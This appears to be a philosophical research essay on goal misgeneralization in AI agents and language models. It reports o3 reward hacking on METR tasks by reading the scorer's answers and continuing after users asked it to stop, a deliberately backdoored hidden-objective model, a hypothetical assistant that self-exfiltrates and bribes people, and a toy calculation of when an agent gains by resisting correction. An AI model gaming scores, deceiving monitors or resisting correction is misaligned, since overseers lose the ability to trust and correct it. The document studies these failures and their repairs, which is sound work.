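It is hard to argue that o3 merely misunderstood the task when it answers that its plan does not fit the user's intention. METR contrasts o3 with an older agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. That agent had no general knowledge of what the game's objects represented or how people meant it to be played, so it could not have recognized that it was exploiting a flaw. Unlike that agent, o3 can compare its plan with what the user wanted and recognize that they differ.

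The false-belief reading remains plausible for the tasks on which o3 answers "yes". The model may have been pursuing the user's goal while wrongly believing that tricks were welcome. METR raises a similar possibility, that models treat some tests as a game in which finding unconventional solutions is part of the challenge. The right reading may therefore differ between tasks, even for one model.

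The question itself may also have suggested to o3 that something was wrong. It sometimes answers "yes," so any such suggestion does not always determine its answer. A better control would be to ask the same question about honest solutions and check that o3 approves of them.

A model's statements about its user deserve more trust than its statements about itself. o3 can say that a plan does not fit the user's intention if it understands the user and the plan, even without insight into its own motives. Models also make false predictions about their own behaviour. METR reports that they claim their safety training means they would never do anything like reward hacking.

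The model's explanation of why it cheated would be a statement of this less reliable kind. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, cites evidence that the reasoning a model writes out before answering often gives false reasons for its answer, and adds that it probably leaves out much of what matters. If o3's explanation were that it cheated to get a high score, this might be true, but it might also be the explanation that people usually give for cheating.

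Training a model to report its aims honestly would not remove the difficulty, because honesty can misgeneralize too. Friedl and colleagues point out that developers want truthful answers to questions that were not part of training. If developers reward a model for answers they have checked, telling the truth and saying what the developers will accept earn the same reward wherever the developers know the answer. The two goals may lead to different answers when someone asks about the model's own goals.

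### Knowing and using

A language model may sincerely and accurately state what the user intends, yet not use that knowledge when it acts. Similarly, a man may remember that his sister's birthday is on Friday if someone asks, but not think of it when he walks past a card shop.

There is evidence of something similar in language models. Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when it completed a sentence that began by saying Rome has a tower, it did not name the Eiffel Tower. The model could use the altered fact when it started from the tower but not from the city. Similarly, asking a model what the user intends might bring out knowledge that asking it to speed up a program does not.

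Mentioning the designer's intentions in the task did not help, though it should have if that were all that had happened with o3. The program that o3 wrote for the graphics processor is even better evidence. In its comments, o3 explained that the program returns the scorer's answer when it can find one, and otherwise does the real computation. So o3 was already distinguishing between doing the task and passing the test as it wrote the program. In the independent rerun, o3's reasoning included the fragment "Real training is unnecessary for scoring", which draws the same distinction.

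OpenAI also let METR read a small sample of o3's normally hidden reasoning, which closely resembled the reasoning o3 gave openly. This makes it less likely that o3 invented the open version afterwards, but o3 produced both texts, and neither directly shows what caused the cheating.

On these tasks, the most plausible reading is that o3 accurately pursues a different goal from the one the user intended. The alternative is that o3 has one state that represents the user's intention correctly when it answers questions, and another that misrepresents it when it acts. But to misrepresent the user's intention, the second state would have to be about that intention, and neither its effects nor its likely history makes it so.

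The evidence does not show exactly what o3's goal is. Pursuing a high score, a passing test or the approval of whoever reads the result would each explain most of what it did. The cheating might also come from a collection of tricks that each worked in training, rather than from a single goal.

### A model with a hidden objective

An experiment at Anthropic helps to distinguish a goal from a collection of tricks. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a model with an unwanted goal. They first taught it about flaws in reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers in place of human raters, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited flaws that it had learned about but had never been trained to exploit.

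A goal of doing whatever reward models rate highly, together with the model's beliefs about what they rate highly, would explain this new behaviour. Separate habits would not, because training had not reinforced it. The maze experiments did not give such clear evidence of a goal state working with indicator states. The mouse had information about the cheese, but nobody showed that it could learn a new fact about cheese and immediately use it.

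The experiment also shows that asking a model about its objective has limits. Marks and colleagues challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with the model without telling them its objective. Three succeeded, using methods that included examining the network's internal activity and searching its training data. The researchers deliberately gave the model its hidden objective, so their result shows that a language model can have one but doesn't show how often ordinary training creates one.

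### Doubts about beliefs and goals

Some philosophers and computer scientists would object to most of this vocabulary. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warns that the better these models imitate human language, the more tempted we are to think they are like us, and that using words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" strengthens the temptation. A sceptic could say that o3 answered "no" because people who discuss such programs usually call them cheating, and the model has learned to continue a text as people would. On this view, o3 neither understood the user nor had a goal of its own.

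In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask separately whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether they are disposed to act in the stable way that beliefs and desires require. They think the case for internal representations is strong.

Othello-GPT learned the board game Othello only by predicting the next move in lists of moves, without any description of the rules or the board. Researchers trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers edited that activity to change a piece on the board, the model's choice of moves changed to suit the new position. The model had therefore learned something that works like a picture of the board, and used it to choose moves.

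Representing a board or a user's intention can help a system predict what comes next. On a teleosemantic theory, training could then give the system's internal state the function of tracking that board or intention. This answers the sceptic's general argument that a system trained to predict words can represent nothing else.

It also suggests how o3 could be right about what the user wants and still pursue something else. Early training rewarded o3 for predicting human writing, including what people write about one another's intentions, while later training rewarded it for high scores. Internal states shaped mainly by early training could have quite different content from those shaped mainly by later training, even within one network.

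The case for beliefs and desires is weaker. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to it, because a small change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and goals to a system only if a few of them can explain a pattern in its behaviour, and there may be no such pattern. The 2026 published version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* still leaves the question open.

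They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a different agent with its own goals, so an agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem the same model wrote the day before. Alternatively, one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the varied behaviour. A goal of pleasing the user does not fit o3's cheating well, since o3 continued to cheat when users explicitly asked it to stop. A goal of pleasing whatever does the scoring would fit better. But o3 cheated in fewer than one in a hundred runs on the larger set of tasks, so such a goal, if it has one, seems to guide it only in certain circumstances.

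### Goals without minds

Chalmers tries to avoid the dispute about minds by using a broader notion than belief and desire. A thermostat has no mind, but he thinks it plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. He calls such states generalized propositional attitudes. A system with these states can still get something wrong. For example, a thermostat next to a radiator can represent a cold room as warm. We can therefore ask whether a system without a mind misrepresents the intended goal or pursues a different one.

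Chalmers's seminar abstract *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the models we talk to as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". It ties each quasi-agent to a conversation and its memory, not to the underlying model. This affects which statements count as evidence. METR questioned o3 in the same conversation where o3 had made its plan, so on this view the same quasi-agent planned to cheat and said that the plan was not what the user wanted. A promise never to cheat made in another conversation would come from a different quasi-agent, and that quasi-agent may have kept it.

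Chalmers sorts theories of content by whether they rely on what a state correlates with (information) or what it leads the system to do (use). He mentions a simple use-based principle for goals, under which a system wants something, roughly, when it acts in a way that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true.

One of METR's coding tasks shows why the last condition matters. o3 often assumed that someone had supplied the answers to the problems and wrote code to read them, although there were none. The code achieved nothing, but it would have earned a high score if o3's belief had been true, so the principle still implies that o3 wanted something like a high score. In these runs, o3 therefore had both a false belief about the means and a goal that the user did not intend.

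The principle does not determine exactly which goal o3 had. If the belief had been true, o3 would also have submitted correct answers, passed the test and finished quickly, and any of these might have been its goal. Chalmers agrees that theories based on use often leave such things undetermined, and notes that theories increasingly combine use with information.

Looking inside the network might narrow the possible explanations, but with current methods researchers can find beliefs more easily than goals. Chalmers gives the example of a feature Anthropic researchers found in Claude that is active when the model flatters its user. The feature might indicate a goal of flattering people, or it might be part of a trait, since a person can be a flatterer without ever thinking about flattery.

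Training a probe to detect goals is also difficult because researchers would need examples of systems whose goals they already knew. They could train probes to read the board from Othello-GPT because they knew where every piece was. The model with a hidden objective comes closest to such an example for goals, because its makers know what they trained it to do. But knowing how it was trained may not reveal the goal it learned, since a hundred mice given the same reward ended up with different preferences.

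## Whether the description changes diagnosis and repair

An engineer who has to repair an agent may doubt that it matters what the agent's goal is about, because neither predicting when the agent could fail nor repairing it requires a theory of content. Under the 2022 definitions, this kind of failure is possible when two goals call for the same behaviour in training and different behaviour later. The obvious repair is to train the agent in situations where the two goals conflict.

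Monster Gridworld supports this view. Shah and colleagues used a 14 by 14 grid that started with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The monsters sometimes moved twice in a turn, so the agent could not reliably outrun them and had good reason to collect shields. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields, while those trained on 100-step episodes collected them only about as often as a randomly moving agent. The researchers trained both groups for at least three billion steps, until performance levelled off, so too little training doesn't explain the difference.

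The agents trained on short episodes may have held the false belief that more monsters were coming, or they may have come to want shields for their own sake. Training on longer episodes solved the problem without anyone finding out which was true. Similarly, moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's training levels made agents much less likely to miss it, whatever their goal had been.

### Variety that nobody thought of

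Shah and colleagues recommend more varied training, but add that it is hard to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before a system is in use. People have failed to do so even for image classifiers. One system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays was more likely to report the disease when the image came from a hospital with sicker patients. Other conditions stay fixed throughout any training possible today. For example, there is no major world war, clean water is fairly cheap in rich countries, and quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones.

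Waiting for a failure before correcting it can do lasting damage. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent that never stops learning earns a point for each tree it chops down. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the agent does best by leaving some alone. At first it was so unskilled that chopping faster was always an improvement. Once it became skilled, it usually cleared the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, a cleared forest never grew back, so further learning could not help the agent.

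Designers who can't vary everything have to choose which situations to add to training, and knowing why the agent fails helps them choose. If it expects too many monsters, it needs experience of monsters staying away, but if it pursues shields for their own sake, it needs situations in which collecting them means getting fewer apples.

### Four explanations and their tests

Suppose the hypothetical scheduler that books Alice into restaurants during the pandemic were real, and its designers did not know why it made these bookings. The table lists four explanations, with a repair and a test for each.

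| Explanation | Repair | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief: it thinks Alice still likes restaurants | Give it evidence | Show it messages in which she turns restaurants down | It switches to video calls without retraining |
| Misapplied concept: it wants to book what suits Alice, but counts whatever she used to do as suiting her | Give it edge cases, or someone to defer to | Tell it that one unusual booking did not suit her, then try a different kind of case | The correction carries over to the new case |
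| Different goal: it wants restaurant bookings | Change what it pursues | Check that it knows what suits her, then offer a choice between that and a restaurant | It books the restaurant |
| Flawed reward: training gave high scores to restaurant bookings she did not want | Change the reward | Apply the training score to unwelcome bookings | They score well |

To test whether the scheduler has misapplied a concept, the designers need a case unlike the pandemic. Suppose Alice ate at the same upstairs restaurant every Friday until she broke her ankle, and the designers tell the scheduler that a table there did not suit her that week. A scheduler whose goal is to suit her, and which defers to people about what that means, can infer that her habits don't always show what suits her. It should then become more likely to book video calls in the pandemic. A scheduler whose goal is to book restaurants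 will at most look for one on the ground floor.

These results are informative only if the scheduler can use what people tell it and isn't merely avoiding punishment.

A flawed reward is a fault in the training, but it doesn't determine what the resulting goal is about. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that designers may specify a goal imperfectly and that the system may then also generalize badly from that specification. If unwelcome bookings score well, the designers should change the reward, but they can't assume that the scheduler was aiming at whatever scored well.

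More variety in training does not by itself repair a flawed reward. Suppose a programmer scores an agent's verdicts on whether code is correct, and she always overlooks a certain kind of bug. The agent scores best by calling code with that bug correct. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that does as well as possible gives the answers the evaluator believes, even where the agent believes otherwise. More examples scored by the same programmer would reinforce the error.

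For simple agents, however, the sceptical engineer is largely right. Nobody can tell the mouse in the maze that a yellow gem doesn't count as a yellow line. People can correct it only by changing its weights, and they would use the same training mazes whether it misrepresented yellow lines or wanted yellow things. The distinction affects the repair once a system can take a correction as information about its goal.

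### Changing what an agent pursues

Training an agent on a new goal may not remove the old one. Brown and Young trained 96 of their maze agents to reach one object and then retrained them, usually on a different one. The preferences the agents learned in the first stage still affected their choices after the second, even when the second object had none of the preferred features. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agents' preference for that feature grew stronger, and they learned less about the second object's new feature. An agent retrained from a red ring to a red cross would therefore tend to prefer crosses less strongly than one that had started with a black ring.

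Each training maze in this part of the study contained only one object, so the agents never had to pass by the old object to reach the new one. This suggests that designers who want to replace a goal should put both targets in the same situation and reward only the new one. Retraining the scheduler on video calls alone might leave it just as likely to choose restaurants when both were available.

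### When better knowledge makes things worse

Making a system understand the world better sounds like a safe improvement. But Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that it can make goal misgeneralization worse. They consider an agent that plans with two learned models. The transition model predicts what each action will lead to, and the reward model predicts how much reward the resulting situation will bring. PlaNet, a real agent of this type, imagines many sequences of actions, predicts the outcome of each, and favours those with the highest predicted reward:

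value of a plan = Σ P(outcome | plan) × R(outcome)

P comes from the transition model and R from the reward model. If R is systematically wrong, improving P makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome.

Suppose a mouse has to choose between two paths, and its designers want it to reach the cheese. The left path leads to the cheese 95% of the time and the right path 5% of the time. Otherwise, each leads to an empty corner. The mouse starts with a map on which the two paths are swapped.

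| The mouse's goal | Reaches the cheese with the swapped map | Reaches the cheese with a correct map |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 5% | 95% |
| The corner | 95% | 5% |

On the false-belief reading, the mouse wants cheese but has a wrong map, so correcting the map repairs the failure. If the mouse instead has a different goal and wants the corner, it had been reaching the cheese only because its map was wrong, and correcting the map causes the failure by sending it to the corner. Real errors are rarely this clear-cut. A better map would change little for a mouse that wants the corner and can already find it.

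On the misrepresentation reading, the mouse's goal is about cheese, but it mistakes the corner for cheese. A better map harms this mouse too, because it leads the mouse to the corner more reliably. The mouse needs a better way to recognise cheese. So the argument of Ngo and colleagues holds on both readings and fails only when someone improves the part of the agent that makes the mistake.

The argument also assumes that the improvement doesn't extend to the reward model. A reward model is a forecast, like the CoinRun critic's estimate, and more experience of rewards could correct it. If "a better world model" includes better forecasts of what earns reward, the planner might come to pursue the right outcome. But the agent would need to receive rewards in the new conditions, and it may not receive any while in use.

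Shah and colleagues use a hypothetical story to illustrate how learning more could make an agent harmful without changing its goal. A programming assistant learns the goal of getting people to click the button that accepts its code, and at first the best way to do this is to write useful code. As it reads more of the internet, it learns that it is a neural network and that people will shut it down if it misbehaves. It then secretly copies itself onto other computers, steals billions of dollars, and bribes people to click the button. Shah and colleagues say the story is speculative and quite implausible in its details.

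Correcting an agent's false beliefs can also lead it to adopt fewer wrong targets. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies planners that propose targets for themselves and estimate whether they can reach them. Such a planner may favour a target because it wrongly believes the target is reachable. The work argues that reducing these delusions reduces both capability failures and goal misgeneralization. Correcting such beliefs would not help the mouse that wants the corner, since the corner is easy to reach.

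### Who has reason to welcome correction

An agent that misrepresents its own goal seems to have a reason to welcome correction, since it would otherwise miss that goal, whereas an agent with a different goal seems to have a reason to resist, since correction would make it stop pursuing that goal. The earlier discussion of the two happiness machines supported this contrast for a machine that defers to people, but the contrast depends on several assumptions about what the agent can do and what it knows.

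Both halves of the claim assume that the agent plans, meaning that it chooses actions for their predicted results, and that it cares about what happens after the correction. An agent that wants only to finish today's task loses nothing if its designers retrain it tomorrow.

The agent must also know that its designers can change it and that this would affect what it does later. The CoinRun agent chooses each move from the current image of the game, so it cannot consider being retrained. Ngo and colleagues define situational awareness as a system's ability to work out which of its knowledge applies to itself and its circumstances, and to use that knowledge when choosing what to do. They report that an early version of GPT-4 answered 85% of a set of difficult questions about topics such as its own architecture and training. This is weaker evidence than unprompted use of such knowledge, which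 resistance would usually require.

An agent will welcome correction only if it also thinks that its current idea of the target may be wrong and that the person correcting it may know better.

For example, imagine a robot gardener that wants to remove weeds but is pulling up lettuce seedlings, which it takes for weeds. Its owner wants to replace its list of weeds. Let q be the robot's estimate of the chance that the owner's list is the right one, and assume that otherwise its own list is right. Working from the right list is worth 1 to the robot and working from the wrong one is worth 0. Resisting costs c and succeeds with probability p. Then:

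value of accepting = q

value of resisting = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q − c

The robot should accept its owner's change to the list whenever p(2q − 1) + c is greater than 0, where p is the chance that resistance would succeed, q is the probability it assigns to her knowing more about lettuce, and c is the penalty for resisting. If p is 0.5 and c is 0.1, it should accept when q is above 0.4. If q is above 0.5, it should accept even when resisting carries no penalty.

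Suppose a second robot wants bare soil. The owner's list would do nothing for its goal, so accepting is worth 0 and resisting is worth p − c, or 0.4 with the same numbers. A robot that wants to remove weeds but misrepresents its target, and is certain that its own list is right, has q = 0. This gives the same values, so it has just as much reason to resist. Having the intended goal therefore makes an agent easier to correct only if the agent also doubts its own understanding of that goal.

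*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override, argues that an agent has an incentive to resist it whatever objective the agent has acquired, even an ordinary one. The sure gardener is an example, since removing weeds is an ordinary goal. An agent that doubts itself is an exception if it thinks an override would probably bring it closer to its own goal.

The contrast also affects how people might detect a dangerous system. Shah and colleagues expect the worst failures to come from models that trick people into thinking they are behaving as intended. A model has a reason to deceive people this way only if it knows that its actions are not what they want. Researchers could look for that knowledge inside the network and penalise deception during training when they find it, but Shah and colleagues warn that the model might learn to fool these methods too.

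Such a search is well suited to detecting a model that understands the intended goal but pursues another, as some language models seem to do when they cheat on a task and admit the user would not approve. It may find nothing in a model that represents the intended goal incorrectly and is sure it is doing what people want. That model would not be deceiving anyone, but it could still be unsafe.

### Keeping several goals open

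Another way to prevent the failure is to avoid settling on one goal when training leaves several possible. Shah and colleagues' flight-booking example shows how this could work. An assistant learns from Alice's past bookings and scores each flight as follows:

score = a × cost + b × stops + d × night

The value of "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 for a daytime one. Alice likes cheap daytime flights without stops, so her weights are a = −1, b = −5 and d = −3. In the bookings the assistant has seen, she chose non-stop flights over flights with a stop. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 predict those choices equally well, but an assistant with these weights will seek out expensive night flights.

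An assistant that kept both sets of weights could notice when they conflicted. Suppose it must choose between two non-stop flights, a daytime one that costs 5 and a night one that costs 9. Alice's weights score them −5 and −12, and the other weights score them 5 and 11. The two sets favour different flights, so the assistant should ask her.

Shah and colleagues suggest doing something similar with neural networks, either by training several of them (an ensemble) or by using networks that represent uncertainty about their own weights. A system that requires every candidate to agree may request help too often. If the system averages the candidates instead, its output depends heavily on the initial probability assigned to each.

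This method doesn't assume any particular description of a finished agent, but it affects which description will be true of the agent it produces. If the assistant treats its three weights as guesses about Alice and revises them when she answers, they work as indicator states, and a wrong booking comes from a false belief about what she likes. If its designers fix the weights permanently, they work more like a goal.

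The CoinRun experiment by Armstrong and colleagues also kept two possible goals open, getting the coin and going right. A person advised one agent on which goal was correct. A second, "prudent" agent got no advice and aimed for the average of the two candidate rewards. It got the coin in 65.42% of test levels, so not committing to one goal gave about half of the advised agent's improvement over the standard agent. The algorithm is proprietary, and some of the researchers, including the lead author, worked for the company Aligned AI, so an independent test would be valuable.

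### Knowing when to ask

An agent can ask for help when it needs it only if some internal signal distinguishes those situations. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand over its next move to an expert, another agent trained with the coin in random places. In one set of tests, the agent asked whenever it was unusually uncertain about what to do. This helped, but it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, when it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of a level. An agent that asked at random moments did significantly better.

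To find out why, the researchers trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask. The controller given the game's images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was on the screen and never when it was absent. The controller given only the agent's internal activity asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was on the screen and 13.4% of the time when it was absent. This second controller had learned to ask near ledges, where a wrong jump could miss a coin.

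Trinh and colleagues take this to suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Shah and colleagues' version of the experiment supports this, since their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible. But Langosco and colleagues' agent did slightly better than chance at hitting coins, which is some evidence against it. If the network does not represent the coin, giving the agent someone to defer to will not help much until it learns to recognise coins, because it can't tell when there is one to ask about.

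Deciding when to ask for help is also a problem outside goal misgeneralization. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of test environments in which an agent must decide when to act alone and when to hand control to an expert, without having interacted with the experts in training. An agent may need help in these environments because it lacks skill, so success would not by itself show that it had the right goal.

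### Finding the cases that matter

Language models can suggest some of the variety that designers overlook. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained a mouse with the cheese in or near the upper right corner of each maze. They then gave GPT-4 sample runs and asked how the training might go wrong. In 80% of their queries, its response pointed out that the training did not distinguish between finding the cheese and reaching the location.

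The researchers next ran the mouse in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, had GPT-4 compare pairs of runs, and trained a reward model on its preferences. They then used this reward model to train the mouse further in the original mazes. The mouse became better at finding cheese elsewhere for seven of the training region sizes they tried, and did about as well as before for three others. It did not improve when the cheese always stayed in the corner. Knowing the difference between the two goals was not enough to teach it to the mouse there, because a reward for finding the cheese and a reward for reaching the corner still favoured the same runs.

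*GIFT* (2026) studies robots that learn a reward function from people. It ties the reward to the person's broad intention instead of to whatever coincided with it in training, so that the robot can adapt to new conditions without retraining. This suits a misapplied concept because it changes which new situations count as achieving the goal. It would do less for a system that understood the person's intention but pursued something else.

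Minimax regret needs no suggestions about what to vary, provided that the right kind of level can arise. As in the maze experiments described earlier, an adversary picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that this would work with ideal training. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy does as well as possible in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum satisfies:

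regret in any mix of levels ≤ ε

The bound covers even a mix in which the cheese is never in the corner. A policy that always ran to the corner would have high regret on that mix, so training could not end with that policy.

Actual training only approximates this. When the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked if 1% of the training mazes had it elsewhere, while the standard method needed about 10%. The strongest version, which could edit levels and was given the best possible score in each, worked in all three games even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. But when it had to estimate the best score, it did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests. Agents seldom opened many chests by luck in levels where chests were scarce, so the method underestimated how much better they could have done.

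Designers can use minimax regret without knowing whether the agent has a false belief, a misapplied concept or a different goal, since training on the right levels could correct any of them. They do need a reliable reward in those levels, and the researchers acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases. The researchers also expect more capable AI systems to make better adversaries, so the same skill that makes a planner with the wrong goal more dangerous could help designers find the levels that expose that goal.
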